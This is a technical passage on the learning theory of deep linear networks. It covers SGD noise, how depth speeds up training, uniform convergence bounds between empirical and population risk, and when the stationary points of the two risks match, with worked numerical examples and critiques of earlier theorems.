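Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, asked whether the resulting noise changes the order of learning. They assumed white Gaussian inputs, fresh examples at every step, and balanced and aligned weights, and approximated SGD by a differential equation with random noise. If the step size divided by the batch size is β and the targets contain noise of variance ν², the variance of the noise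 acting on one component is

β L² (2(s − a)² + ν²) a^(4(L−1)/L)

per unit of time. Without target noise, this vanishes once the network has learned the component completely. It is largest when a = 2(L − 1)s/(3L − 2), which is half of s for two layers and 60% of s for four. The noise therefore peaks while the network is learning the component, and then dies away.

The noise also vanishes when a = 0. Its standard deviation contains the same factor a^(2−2/L) as the pull of the gradient, so both are tiny on a plateau, and the noise does little to move the network off it. This fits experiments in which a six-layer network learned five components in order of size with both SGD and ordinary gradient descent, but took longer with SGD. The order also held when the weights were not exactly balanced or aligned. The equation predicts the timing less well. In one comparison, SGD needed 200 units of time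 to learn every component, while a simulation of the equation needed 30.

### Can depth speed up training?

In October 2026, Watanabe and colleagues proved that extra layers can make the loss fall faster after training escapes the origin, but only on difficult tasks. They studied networks with one output whose inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the part of the loss from input directions with variance below x is proportional to x^γ. A small γ makes the task difficult because much of the signal lies in directions where the inputs barely vary.

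A single layer takes time of about 1/x to learn a direction with variance x. At time t, the remaining loss comes from directions with variance below about 1/t, so it falls like t^(−γ). With L nearly balanced layers, their product A changes faster by a factor of about ‖A‖^(2(L−1)/L). In the rescaled time τ, defined by dτ/dt = ‖A‖^(2(L−1)/L), the loss falls like τ^(−γ) at every depth.

If γ > 1, the norm of A levels off, so τ grows in proportion to t and depth does not change the exponent. If γ < 1, the norm keeps growing, with ‖A‖² proportional to τ^(1−γ). The clock therefore speeds up:

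dτ/dt ∝ τ^((1−γ)(L−1)/L), which gives τ ∝ t^(L/(1+γ(L−1))).

The loss then falls like t to the power −γL/(1 + γ(L − 1)). For γ = 0.5:

| Layers | Exponent | Increase in time for a 100-fold lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 10,000 times |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.75 | about 460 times |

A 2025 analysis by Bordelon and Pehlevan predicted the same exponent at every depth. Watanabe and colleagues trace the difference to a relation that holds for two layers, which the earlier analysis also applied to deeper networks. They also prove that the improvement persists with standard random initialization on difficult tasks, although deeper networks need more input dimensions before it becomes visible. On a regression task built from the image data set CIFAR-5M, with γ about 0.48, deeper linear networks learned faster. Nonlinear networks showed the same pattern more weakly.

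Time in the theorem is gradient flow time on the population risk, not the number of gradient descent steps. The factor that speeds up the flow also increases the curvature of the loss, so gradient descent needs a smaller step size to remain stable as A grows. If the step size shrinks by the same factor, each step advances τ by the same amount, and the loss falls as a power law in the number of steps, with exponent γ at any depth.

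## How fast does the empirical risk approach the population risk?

If the weights are bounded, the largest gap between the two risks shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Zhou and Feng proved this for deep linear networks, but their bound also grows with the number of weights p. A direct calculation with second moments gives a smaller bound that does not contain p and depends on depth only through R^L, the limit on the norm of the end-to-end matrix.

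### Why the bound must hold for all weights at once

If the weights are fixed before the sample is drawn, the empirical risk is an average of n independent losses, so it typically differs from the population risk by order 1/√n. But training selects weights that have low loss on the sample, and part of that low loss is due to chance.

With 50 independent standard normal inputs and a single target that is pure noise with variance 1, the best map is zero, and its population risk is 0.5. Least squares on 100 examples finds a map with an average empirical risk of 0.25 but an average population risk of 1.01. The zero map does not depend on the data, and its empirical risk averages exactly 0.5.

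A uniform bound solves this problem. If the gap is at most ε for all allowed weights at once, it is at most ε for whichever weights training picks. Let θ̂ minimise the empirical risk and θ° the population risk, both among the allowed weights. Then

population risk of θ̂ ≤ empirical risk of θ̂ + ε ≤ empirical risk of θ° + ε ≤ population risk of θ° + 2ε.

Training on the sample therefore costs at most 2ε compared with training on the true distribution.

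### The theorem

Zhou and Feng assume that the inputs have mean zero and length at most B, and that they are sub-Gaussian with parameter τ. This means that in every direction their tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation τ. Each layer has Frobenius norm at most R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, all allowed weights satisfy

|empirical risk − population risk| ≤ c τ max(√d_L τ R^(2L), R^L) √((p log(nL) + log(8/δ))/n),

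where c is a constant. The sample size n must be at least a constant times the larger of p log L/d_L and L B⁴/(d_L p δ² τ⁴ log L). They summarise the rate as R^(2L)√(p log L)/√n, which leaves out √d_L and log n.

A companion theorem bounds the distance between the two gradients by

c τ ω √(L max_j d_j d_(j−1)) √((p log(nL) + log(12/δ))/n),

where ω is the largest of τ√d_0 R^(2L−1), √d_0 R^(2L−1) and R^(L−1). With enough samples, a point where one risk has a tiny gradient is therefore a point where the other does too, which is the first step towards matching their stationary points.

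Zhou and Feng also apply the first theorem to the minimiser of the empirical risk. They bound its expected gap and its stability, which is the average change in its loss when one example is missing from the training data. Their proof relies on these two quantities being equal. They are equal if a fresh example replaces the missing one and the loss is measured on the removed example. But Zhou and Feng define stability using the loss on a fresh example, and then the two can differ greatly. For the mean of n observations with variance 1, the expected gap is 1/n, but the change on a fresh example is only about 1/(2n²). The bound on the gap does not depend on this equality because it follows from the uniform bound.

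The conference version of the paper puts the gradient first. Zhou and Feng (2018), in *Empirical risk landscape analysis for understanding deep neural networks*, give the rate

R^(2L) √(L √(max_j d_j) s log(p/L)/n),

where s is the number of nonzero weights. This is a large improvement. For five layers of width 100 with R = τ = 1 and no zero weights, the factor multiplying 1/√n falls from 500,000 to about 1,600, ignoring constants and logarithms. If only 5% of the weights are nonzero, it falls to about 350.

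### How the proof works

There are infinitely many allowed settings of the weights, so the proof replaces them with a finite grid.

The allowed weights of layer j form a ball of radius R in d_j d_(j−1) dimensions. A grid of at most (3RL/ε)^(d_j d_(j−1)) points can come within ε/L of every point in this ball. Combining the grids of all the layers gives at most (3RL/ε)^p points, and every allowed θ lies within ε of one of them.

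At a single grid point the weights are fixed, so standard concentration inequalities apply. The output Ax is sub-Gaussian with parameter at most R^L τ, because the norm of A is at most R^L. When the term with R^(2L) dominates, the probability that the two risks differ by more than a small amount t is at most about

exp(−c n t² / (d_L R^(4L) τ⁴)).

The probability that this happens at one or more grid points is at most the number of grid points times this expression. To keep this bound small, n t² must exceed d_L R^(4L) τ⁴ p log(3RL/ε), up to a constant. Solving for t gives the theorem's main term. The factor √p comes entirely from this step, because the logarithm of the number of grid points is proportional to p.

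Between grid points, the loss changes by at most ε times its largest gradient, which is of order √L B² R^(2L−1) if the targets have norm at most R^L. Zhou and Feng set ε = 3R/n, which makes the change of order 1/n and turns log(3RL/ε) into log(nL). They control the change with Markov's inequality, which introduces δ² into the condition on n. Markov's inequality isn't necessary here, because their gradient bound holds for every allowed input.

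The factor √d_L is unnecessary too. Zhou and Feng allow every coordinate of the output to have scale R^L, but the squares of these scales add up to at most ‖A‖² ≤ R^(2L). Using this bound on the sum removes √d_L and avoids a lemma that requires the coordinates of Ax to be independent, which they usually are not.

### A shorter route through second moments

The grid treats the loss as a general function of p weights. For a linear network we know much more, since both risks are the same function of A and the second moments. Write E_xx, E_xy and E_yy for the sampling errors, that is, the sample moments minus the true ones. Subtracting the two risks gives

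gap = ½ tr(A E_xx Aᵀ) − tr(A E_xy) + ½ tr E_yy.

The first trace is at most ‖A‖² times the spectral norm of E_xx, written ‖E_xx‖_op. The second is at most ‖A‖‖E_xy‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Since ‖A‖ ≤ R^L,

|gap| ≤ ½R^(2L) ‖E_xx‖_op + R^L ‖E_xy‖ + ½|tr E_yy|.

This holds for all allowed weights at once, and we needed no grid to prove it. Randomness enters only through the three sampling errors, which do not depend on the network. The last term is the same for every setting of the weights, so it cannot affect which setting looks best. (The proof with the grid treats the target as fixed, so it has no such term.)

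To compare the two bounds, take five layers, all widths equal to 100, R = 1, standard normal inputs, and independent targets with variance 1. Then p = 50,000, and the theorem's leading factor is √d_L √p = 10 × 223.6 ≈ 2,236. For large n, ‖E_xx‖_op is about 2√(d_0/n) = 20/√n and ‖E_xy‖ is about √(d_0 d_L/n) = 100/√n. The second-moment bound is therefore about (10 + 100)/√n, with a leading factor of 110.

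We can lower this further. A is the product of W_L, which has norm at most R, and the remaining layers, whose product has norm at most R^(L−1). The singular values of a product of two matrices add up to at most the product of their Frobenius norms, so those of A add up to at most R^L. This lets us use the spectral norm of E_xy instead of its Frobenius norm:

|tr(A E_xy)| ≤ R^L ‖E_xy‖_op.

In the example, ‖E_xy‖_op is about (√d_0 + √d_L)/√n = 20/√n, and the leading factor drops to 30.

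| Bound on the risk gap | Hidden width 100 | Hidden width 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem, as stated | 2,236 | 17,900 |
| Theorem without √d_L | 224 | 1,790 |
| Second moments, Frobenius norm of E_xy | 110 | 110 |
| Second moments, spectral norm of E_xy | 30 | 30 |

Each entry is a factor that multiplies 1/√n. The entries for the theorem omit constants and logarithms, and those for the second-moment bounds omit the term in E_yy. The inputs and outputs have width 100 in both columns.

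Apart from the term in E_yy, the last bound is at most twice the true worst-case gap. For any unit vectors u and v, a network of any depth and any hidden widths can compute both R^L u vᵀ and −R^L u vᵀ with layers of norm R. Changing the sign of A reverses the sign of tr(A E_xy) and leaves tr(A E_xx Aᵀ) unchanged, so for one of the two maps both terms contribute to the gap with the same sign. Choosing v to maximize |vᵀE_xx v| makes the gap at least ½R^(2L)‖E_xx‖_op, and choosing u and v to maximize |vᵀE_xy u| makes it at least R^L‖E_xy‖_op. The larger of these lower bounds is at least half their sum. The worst-case gap therefore shrinks like 1/√n and grows with R^L, but the hidden widths have almost no effect on it.

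The same method works for gradients. The error in the gradient for layer j is

(W_L ··· W_(j+1))ᵀ (A E_xx − E_yx) (W_(j−1) ··· W_1)ᵀ,

where E_yx is the transpose of E_xy. Its norm is at most R^(2L−1)‖E_xx‖_op + R^(L−1)‖E_xy‖_op. Combining L layers multiplies this by √L. In the example with five layers this gives about 89/√n, compared with factors of 500,000 and 1,600 from the two versions of the grid argument.

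### Do deeper and wider networks need more data?

Zhou and Feng conclude from their theorems that deeper networks and networks with more weights need more training samples, that designers should avoid extremely wide layers, and that regularisation helps because it keeps the weights small. They add that this fits the trend towards deep, thin networks.

An upper bound that grows with p doesn't show that the error grows with p, so the advice about size does not follow. Suppose that a linear network has no bottleneck, the sample Σ_xx is invertible, and R is large enough to allow the least-squares map for the sample. Every global minimum of the empirical risk then computes that map, so the gap after successful training is the same whether the network has two layers or fifty, and whether its hidden layers have width 100 or 10,000.

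In the pure-noise example with d_0 inputs, the gap averages

½(d_0/n + d_0/(n − d_0 − 1)).

The minimiser's average gap does not depend on p, and for large n it falls like 1/n, faster than the uniform bound. With 50 inputs, it is 0.76 for 100 examples and 0.05 for 1,000. The uniform bound falls more slowly because it has to cover the weights for which sampling errors make the gap largest, and that gap is much larger than the minimiser's average.

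Avoiding wide layers can even be harmful, because Du and Hu's theorem guarantees fast training only when the hidden layers are wide, and the second-moment bound does not grow with their width.

With R fixed at 1.1, the factor R^(2L) grows with depth, from 2.6 for five layers to about 13,800 for fifty. This growth reflects the much larger maps that the deeper network can compute within the same limit on each layer. However, if two networks of different depths compute the same map, the gap between empirical and population risk is the same for both.

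A limit on each layer also gives a poor estimate of the size of A. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, use a theorem that says how large the layers must be. If no hidden layer is narrower than both input and output, the smallest possible sum of squared layer norms for a map with singular values s_1, s_2, ... is

L (s_1^(2/L) + s_2^(2/L) + ...).

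For the identity map on 100 dimensions, this is 100L. A network that computes the identity therefore needs R of at least 10, whatever its depth. With five layers and R = 10, R^(2L) is 10 billion, although ‖A‖² is only 100. Putting R into the second-moment bound gives about 10¹¹/√n, whereas using the singular values of A directly gives 3,000/√n.

The advice to regularise is better supported, though the gap depends on the size of A rather than on the sizes of the individual layers. Doubling one layer and halving the next leaves A, and therefore the gap, unchanged. By the same theorem, weight decay amounts to penalising the sum of the s_i^(2/L), where the s_i are the singular values of A. As the depth L grows, each nonzero singular value adds nearly the same amount to this sum, so the penalty favours maps of low rank.

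Zhou and Feng describe their rate as tight, but they prove no lower bound, and the calculation above improves on it. They also call it tighter than a bound based on the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. That comparison omits the factor √d_L R^(2L) from their result, and it compares a bound on squared error with one on misclassification.

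### Bounds based on the norms of the layers

A different line of research had already removed the dependence on p for networks with activation functions. It uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of networks can fit noise. Each training example is given a random sign, and the complexity is how well the best network in the class can correlate its outputs with those signs.

For a linear network with one output and random signs ε_i, the largest value of (1/n) Σ_i ε_i A x_i is R^L times the length of (1/n) Σ_i ε_i x_i. This length is at most B/√n on average, so the Rademacher complexity is at most R^L B/√n for any depth L.

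Activation functions make this harder. In 2015 Neyshabur and colleagues peeled off the layers one at a time. Each layer contributed a factor R for its norm and a factor 2 for removing the activation function, which gave 2^L R^L B/√n. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, avoided the factor 2^L by peeling inside the logarithm of an average of exponentials. The factors of 2 still multiply to 2^L, but they enter the bound only through the logarithm, as L log 2, and tuning a free parameter reduces their effect to a factor of about √L.

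| Bound for R = 1 and B = 10, as a factor multiplying 1/√n | 5 layers | 50 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 320 | 10¹⁶ |
| Golowich and colleagues | 36 | 93 |
| Linear network, direct calculation | 10 | 10 |

These numbers assume a loss whose slope is at most one. The slope of the squared loss grows with the error, which can reach about R^L B, so the bound on its gap has another factor of R^L. The two factors multiply to R^(2L), which agrees with the second-moment bound.

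Rademacher complexity takes the best fit over the whole class, and Golowich and colleagues describe it as a standard tool for controlling uniform convergence. Zhou and Feng were therefore mistaken to argue that their theorem was stronger than Neyshabur and colleagues' because it holds even for the worst weights.

Golowich and colleagues also found a bound with no separate dependence on depth or width, provided that the product of the layer norms stays bounded. This bound shrinks more slowly with n, at a rate of order n^(−1/4). They warn that the condition is restrictive in practice, because a Frobenius norm of 2 in every layer makes the bound grow like 2^L. A random 100 × 100 layer that preserves lengths on average has a Frobenius norm of about 10. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines their main result by using both the Frobenius and the spectral norm of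 each layer.

Spectral norms are usually much smaller than Frobenius norms. A 2017 bound by Bartlett and colleagues contains the product of the spectral norms, but it also contains other factors that grow at least like L^(3/2). Golowich and colleagues proved that limiting the spectral norms alone cannot give a bound independent of the network's size, and that a bound must generally contain some product of norms.

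Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, think such lower bounds reflect the scale of the outputs more than the complexity of the networks. The linear case supports this view, since the maps ±R^L u vᵀ that made the second-moment bound nearly exact have rank one and produce a large gap between empirical and population risk only because they are large. If the loss is bounded, large outputs affect this gap less, and a bound based on the number of weights can be tighter than one based on a product of norms.

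For a bounded loss, Nong and Ledent bound the gap by a term of order √(L s/n), up to logarithms, where s is again the number of nonzero weights. Like the 2018 bound for gradients, this bound is smaller when fewer weights are nonzero, but it has no factor R^(2L). For weights that are small but not exactly zero, they split each layer into a few large entries, which they count, and many small ones, whose contribution they bound using their norm. In the example with five layers, √(Ls) is 500 if no weights are zero and about 112 if 5% are nonzero.

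For linear networks, counting the weights in the factors is still wasteful, since only A matters. Ledent and colleagues prove a bound in which the required number of samples grows like

(d_0 + d_L) × rank(A),

up to logarithms, for bounded losses with bounded slope. If A has rank 5 and both input and output have width 100, this is 1,000, compared with p = 50,000. Depth adds no further factor. For nonlinear networks whose weight matrices all have rank r, their bound requires a number of samples proportional to the width times rL².

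The bounds are still inaccurate for practical networks. Ledent and colleagues call the earlier norm-based bounds largely vacuous by wide margins, meaning that the error they guarantee is higher than the worst possible error. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) cites evidence that norm-based bounds are sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation, so that a network with a worse bound can predict better, and notes that many of them contain constants nobody can compute. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) replaces the norm products with a measure that depends on the trained network and the data, and obtains exponentially tighter rates.

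## Do the stationary points of the two risks match?

The stationary points of the two risks match if the components of the task have distinct, positive eigenvalues and the sample is large enough to tell them apart. Each stationary point of the population risk then has a nearby counterpart of the same kind for the empirical risk. This follows from the list of stationary maps, which has the same form for both risks. The standard theorem cannot establish the match because it requires an invertible Hessian, and almost no stationary point of a deep linear network has one.

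### Matching points with an invertible Hessian

Two functions can be close in value and still have very different stationary points. Adding 0.001 sin(1000w) to ½w² changes its value by at most 0.001, but the sum has more than 600 stationary points instead of one. The sine term changes the slope by up to 1, so a bound below 1 on the difference between the gradients would rule out this example.

*The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses* (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016) builds a general method on this idea. It proves that for bounded weights, and under conditions on the noise and the smoothness of the loss, the gradient and Hessian of the empirical risk come within order √(p log n/n) of their population counterparts. The method also requires the population risk to be *strongly Morse*, meaning that wherever its gradient norm is at most ε, every eigenvalue of its Hessian has absolute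 value at least η. On the boundary of the allowed weights, the gradient norm must exceed ε.

Suppose that the gradients of the two risks differ by at most ε/2 and their Hessians by at most η/2. Where the population gradient exceeds ε, the empirical gradient cannot be zero. In the remaining regions, no Hessian eigenvalue can reach zero as we gradually deform the population risk into the empirical risk, so a stationary point can move but cannot vanish, split or change its index, which is the number of negative eigenvalues. It also cannot leave its region, because the gradient is never zero on the boundary. Each population stationary point therefore corresponds to exactly one empirical stationary point of the same index. Since the curvature stays above η/2 in absolute value, the distance between the two points is at most about 2/η times the difference between the gradients.

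Mei and colleagues used this to show that certain non-convex classification and regression problems have a single local minimum once the sample size exceeds a constant times d log d, where d is the number of inputs. For a mixture of two equally likely Gaussians, they found two global minima that differ only in the order of the Gaussians. This symmetry is harmless because swapping two labels leaves the minima isolated, whereas the symmetry of a linear network is continuous.

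### What the theorem covers in a linear network

Zhou and Feng adapted the method to deep linear networks. They consider only the stationary points of the population risk where every Hessian eigenvalue has absolute value at least ζ > 0. If n is at least a constant times p log L/ζ² and meets a second condition that does not involve ζ, each of these points corresponds to a stationary point of the empirical risk with the same index. The distance between the two points is at most 2/ζ times the bound on the gradient gap from the previous section. Zhou and Feng conclude that the two risks have exactly matching minima and saddles.

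But for any deep linear network, the theorem can apply only at the origin. At every other stationary point, the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, because rescaling two neighbouring layers by reciprocal factors moves the weights along a curve of stationary points.

General changes of basis add more zero eigenvalues. In the earlier 200-weight network with an invertible A*, exactly 100 of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero at each global minimum. The theorem therefore does not cover the minima that training is supposed to find.

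Only the origin remains. With three or more layers, the Hessian there is the zero matrix, as in the three-weight example. With two layers, the second-order part of the loss is

−tr(W_2 W_1 Σ_xy).

A hidden unit with incoming weights b and outgoing weights c contributes −bᵀΣ_xy c to this. The Hessian therefore has d_1 identical blocks, one for each hidden unit. Each block's eigenvalues are plus and minus each singular value of Σ_xy, and |d_0 − d_2| additional zeros. The Hessian is invertible only if Σ_xy is, which requires the input and output to have the same width. An autoencoder with an invertible Σ_xx meets this condition. For A* = diag(2, 1), white inputs and two hidden units, the eight eigenvalues are 2, 1, −1 and −2, each occurring twice.

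The theorem adds nothing even at the origin, which is stationary for both risks whatever the data and so matches itself. The origin's index is d_0 d_1 for both risks as long as the true and sample versions of Σ_xy are invertible.

Wendin and Altafini miss the exception because they show only that some direction v satisfies vᵀHv = 0. When H has eigenvalues of both signs, such a direction can exist even if no eigenvalue is zero. In the two-weight example, moving one weight alone from the origin does not change the loss, but H has no zero eigenvalue there.

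Weight decay does not remove the degeneracy. It penalises rescaling, but rotating a hidden layer changes neither the product of the weight matrices nor their norms. If every hidden layer has at least two units, every stationary point except the origin is therefore still degenerate.

### A small gradient is not a zero gradient

Zhou and Feng acknowledge that degenerate points have no unique partners. They argue that a degenerate stationary point of the population risk has a small empirical gradient, and wrongly conclude that it is also a stationary point of the empirical risk.

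Take the earlier task with A* = diag(2, 1), white inputs and noiseless targets. The weights W_1 = diag(2, 0) and W_2 = diag(1, 0) form a saddle of the population risk. Suppose that in the sample both inputs have variance 1, but they happen to have a correlation of 0.1. The empirical gradient with respect to W_2 is then

(A − A*) Σ_xx W_1ᵀ,

computed with the sample moments. One of its entries is −0.2, so gradient descent would move away at once. No other factorization of diag(2, 0) helps, because this map is no longer on the list of stationary maps for the sample.

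A point with a small gradient need not be near a stationary point. For example, the function w³ has a degenerate stationary point at zero. Adding 0.01w changes its gradient by only 0.01, but the new function has no stationary points. Subtracting 0.01w instead produces two stationary points, at about ±0.058, one of which is a local minimum. This could not happen if the Hessian were invertible. Adding 0.01w to ½w², for instance, only moves the minimum from 0 to −0.01.

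### Matching the maps

The degeneracy arises because the same end-to-end matrix can be factored in many ways, so it helps to compare the end-to-end matrices first. Wendin and Altafini treat all weights with the same product as one point and show that the stationary points are then isolated when the data are sufficiently regular.

Both risks obey the subset formula. If the sample Σ_xx is invertible, the stationary maps of the empirical risk are

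Â_S = P̂_S Â*, with loss ½(tr Σ̂_yy − sum of λ̂_i over S),

where hats mark quantities computed from the sample. The number of stationary maps is the same for both risks if Σ and Σ̂ have the same number of positive eigenvalues and none of these are repeated. It remains to show that maps with the same S are close.

*Losses.* Weyl's inequality says that no eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix moves by more than the spectral norm of the perturbation:

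|λ̂_i − λ_i| ≤ ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖_op.

The stationary losses therefore converge as Σ̂ and Σ̂_yy do, typically at a rate of 1/√n. If ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖_op is less than half the smallest gap between eigenvalues, the order of the eigenvalues is also unambiguous.

*Maps.* The eigenvectors need separated eigenvalues. The Davis–Kahan theorem bounds their rotation by a constant times ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖_op divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. Adding the projectors for the individual eigenvectors extends this to any set S. The map then converges because

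‖Â_S − A_S‖ ≤ ‖P̂_S − P_S‖ ‖Â*‖ + ‖Â* − A*‖.

To keep the rotation below a fixed angle, n has to grow like one over the square of the gap.

In the diag(2, 1) example, suppose that the sample inputs are uncorrelated and have second moments 1.05 and 0.9 instead of 1 and 1. The sample eigenvalues are then 4 × 1.05 = 4.2 and 0.9. Since the targets are noiseless, Â* equals A*, and the eigenvectors do not rotate, so all four stationary maps stay exactly where they were. Only the losses change:

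| Components learned | A | Population loss | Empirical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| second only | diag(0, 1) | 2 | 2.1 |
| first only | diag(2, 0) | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| both | diag(2, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The sample with correlation 0.1 has the opposite effect. Its eigenvalues are 4.01 and 0.99, so the losses barely change, but the eigenvectors rotate by 3.8 degrees. The stationary map for the first component changes from diag(2, 0) to a matrix with rows (1.99, 0.07) and (0.13, 0.004), about 0.15 away in Frobenius norm.

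### From the maps back to the weights

We can turn every stationary point of one risk into a stationary point of the other by changing only the first and last layers. Matching the maps is not enough to match the weights, because only some factorizations of a stationary map are stationary.

Absorb Σ_xx^(1/2) into W_1, so that the population risk is ½‖A − Q‖² plus a constant, with Q = A* Σ_xx^(1/2). Do the same with the sample moments to get Q̂. Take the singular value decompositions Q = U D Vᵀ and Q̂ = Û D̂ V̂ᵀ, and let s_i and ŝ_i be the singular values, whose squares are λ_i and λ̂_i. Assume that none of them are zero. Given a stationary point of the population risk with set S, replace

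W_L by M W_L and W_1 by W_1 N, with M = Û Uᵀ and N = V K V̂ᵀ.

The matrix K is diagonal. Its entries are ŝ_i/s_i for components in S and s_i/ŝ_i for the rest, with ones in any remaining places. The first choice turns the product P_S Q into P̂_S Q̂, the correct map for the sample. The second makes the new error satisfy

Mᵀ (P̂_S Q̂ − Q̂) Nᵀ = P_S Q − Q.

We now substitute this into the gradient for each layer. For the middle layers, the empirical gradient at the new weights equals the population gradient at the old weights. For the first and last layers, it equals the corresponding population gradient multiplied by an invertible matrix. Since the old weights are a stationary point of the population risk, all of these gradients are zero, so the new weights are a stationary point of the empirical risk.

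The substitution is invertible, so for each S it pairs the stationary points of the two risks one to one. This holds at any depth, including for degenerate points. The substitution also preserves the ranks that Achour and colleagues use to classify saddles, so under their assumptions paired points have the same type (global minimum, strict saddle or non-strict saddle).

As the sample grows, M and N approach the identity if we choose the signs of matching eigenvectors consistently. If every layer has norm at most R, each of the two changed layers moves by at most R times the distance of M or N from the identity. Undoing the absorption of Σ_xx^(1/2) adds another small change to W_1. The paired stationary points therefore approach each other at the usual rate of 1/√n, with a constant that depends on the eigenvalue gaps.

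The sample with uncorrelated inputs has Q̂ = diag(2.05, 0.95). In this sample, the partner of the saddle with W_1 = diag(2, 0) and W_2 = diag(1, 0) has the same W_2 and, in absorbed form, W_1 = diag(2.05, 0). Dividing this W_1 by 1.02, the square root of the sample second moment, gives diag(2, 0) again, which agrees with the table.

### Equal or missing components

Distinct eigenvalues are essential for the stationary points to match. For example, let the target be the identity map on two white inputs, so that both eigenvalues of Σ are 1. Projection onto any line is then a stationary map of the population risk. If the sample inputs have variance 1 and any nonzero correlation, the empirical risk has only two such maps, the projections onto the two diagonals. The map diag(1, 0) is at distance 1 from both, and more data need not reduce this distance.

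A component with eigenvalue zero causes a different mismatch. Suppose A* = diag(2, 0) and the second output is pure noise. With white sample inputs, chance correlations might give Â* = diag(2, 0.1). In a two-layer network, the weights W_1 = diag(2, 0) and W_2 = diag(1, 0) are a global minimum of the population risk but a strict saddle of the empirical risk. Fitting the noise lowers the empirical loss by 0.005. More data would reduce this amount but would almost never make it exactly zero, so the mismatch would remain.

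Even without a condition on the eigenvalues, every empirical stationary point with bounded weights lies near a population stationary point when the gradient error is small enough. For bounded weights, the norm of the population gradient has a positive minimum outside any fixed neighbourhood of the population stationary points. If the gradient error is below that minimum, the empirical gradient cannot be zero outside the neighbourhood. *On the Uniform Convergence of Subdifferentials in Stochastic Optimization and Learning* (2024) uses the same argument for a nonsmooth loss. The population stationary points of that loss include a sphere of vectors orthogonal to the true vector, and the empirical stationary points lie near the population set when the sample size is at least a constant times the dimension.

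A point near a saddle of the population risk need not be a saddle of the empirical risk, especially when the loss has kinks. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) proves that sharp spurious minima of the empirical risk can gather at strict saddles of the population risk as n grows. In its simplest example, the population risk is −t² and sampling adds a small random multiple of |t|. The coefficient is positive half the time, which makes zero a local minimum because the |t| term outweighs −t² near zero. This cannot happen in a linear network with squared loss, because its risk is a polynomial in the weights and so has no kinks.

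### Theorems for degenerate risks

*The Landscape of Non-convex Empirical Risk with Degenerate Population Risk* (Li, Tang and Wakin, 2019) replaces the strongly Morse condition with a weaker one. Wherever the population risk's gradient norm is at most ε, the smallest eigenvalue of its Hessian must be either at least η or at most −η. Zero eigenvalues are therefore allowed only if another eigenvalue is at most −η. If the gradients of the two risks differ by at most ε/2 and their Hessians by at most η/2, their local minima correspond one to one. In a region around strict saddles of the population risk, any saddles of the empirical risk are also strict, but their number may differ.

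The stationary points of the two risks can differ. In one experiment, the task was to recover a two-dimensional vector, up to sign, from random linear measurements of its outer product with itself. With 3 measurements, the empirical risk could have spurious local minima. With 10, its minima usually matched those of the population risk, but it could have extra saddles, and these still appeared with 1,000 measurements. The population risk has zero curvature in one direction at its saddle, so a slight downward curvature from sampling can split the saddle into several stationary points. For example, subtracting 0.01w² from w⁴ increases the number of stationary points from one to three.

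Deep linear networks violate even this weaker condition, because the changes of basis make the smallest Hessian eigenvalue zero at a global minimum. Li and colleagues face a similar problem when they factor a matrix as UUᵀ, since rotating the columns of U doesn't change the product. They solve it by treating all rotated versions of U as one point, which requires U to have full rank.

For a linear network, the corresponding step would be to treat all factorizations related by a change of basis as one point and to allow only end-to-end matrices of the largest possible rank. Without a bottleneck, this would exclude every saddle when A* has full rank. With a bottleneck, it would keep the strict saddles where the network uses its full width but learns the wrong components. It would exclude all the non-strict saddles, so the theorem would not cover the points that slow training most.

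Working with one rank at a time recovers more. *The Thalweg and the Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Networks without Hessians* (2026) proves that the stationary points of the network correspond to those of the loss on matrices of rank exactly r, for each r up to the narrowest width. With white inputs, the curvatures of the loss on this set are 1 and, for each kept component i and omitted component j,

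1 ± √(λ_j/λ_i).

None of these curvatures is zero if the eigenvalues are distinct, so the argument of Mei and colleagues works on each set separately. In the diag(2, 1) example, the last two curvatures are 0.5 and 1.5 at diag(2, 0), and −1 and 3 at diag(0, 1). But treating the sets separately makes diag(2, 0) count as a minimum, although it is a saddle in a wide network, because lowering the loss from there requires a matrix of higher rank.

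The eigenvectors themselves satisfy the weaker condition. Li, Tang and Wakin (2021), in *Landscape Correspondence of Empirical and Population Risks in the Eigendecomposition Problem*, search for the r leading eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix by minimising a weighted quadratic function of r orthonormal vectors. The weights r, r − 1, ..., 1 remove the freedom to rotate the vectors among themselves. Their condition holds with

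ε = g/(72r) and η = 0.11g,

where g is the smallest gap among the first r + 1 eigenvalues. For a single eigenvector they prove the better constants ε = 0.2g and η = 0.3g.

For Σ = diag(4, 1), the eigenvalue gap is 3, so ε is 0.6 and η is 0.9. In the sample with correlation 0.1, ‖Σ̂ − Σ‖_op is 0.2. The gradients of the two risks therefore differ by at most 1.5 times this, or 0.3, and the Hessians by at most 2 times this, or 0.4. The theorem's limits are 0.3 for the gradients and 0.45 for the Hessians, so it just applies.

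Li and colleagues consider their result more general than the Davis–Kahan theorem, which requires consecutive eigenvectors, because their stationary points can contain any r eigenvectors in any order. However, they bound the distance only between local minima of the two risks. For a linear network, applying Davis–Kahan to one eigenvector at a time also locates the saddles.

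## Which global minimum does training choose, and how well does it predict?

The starting weights largely determine which global minimum training reaches, though the step size and depth can also affect it. If the weights start small and the sample includes every output, the network ends near the smallest map that fits the data, regardless of the network's depth. If some outputs are missing, deeper networks tend to learn maps of low rank. Neither tendency guarantees good predictions, which also depend on how the task relates to the inputs.

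### One sample and two inputs

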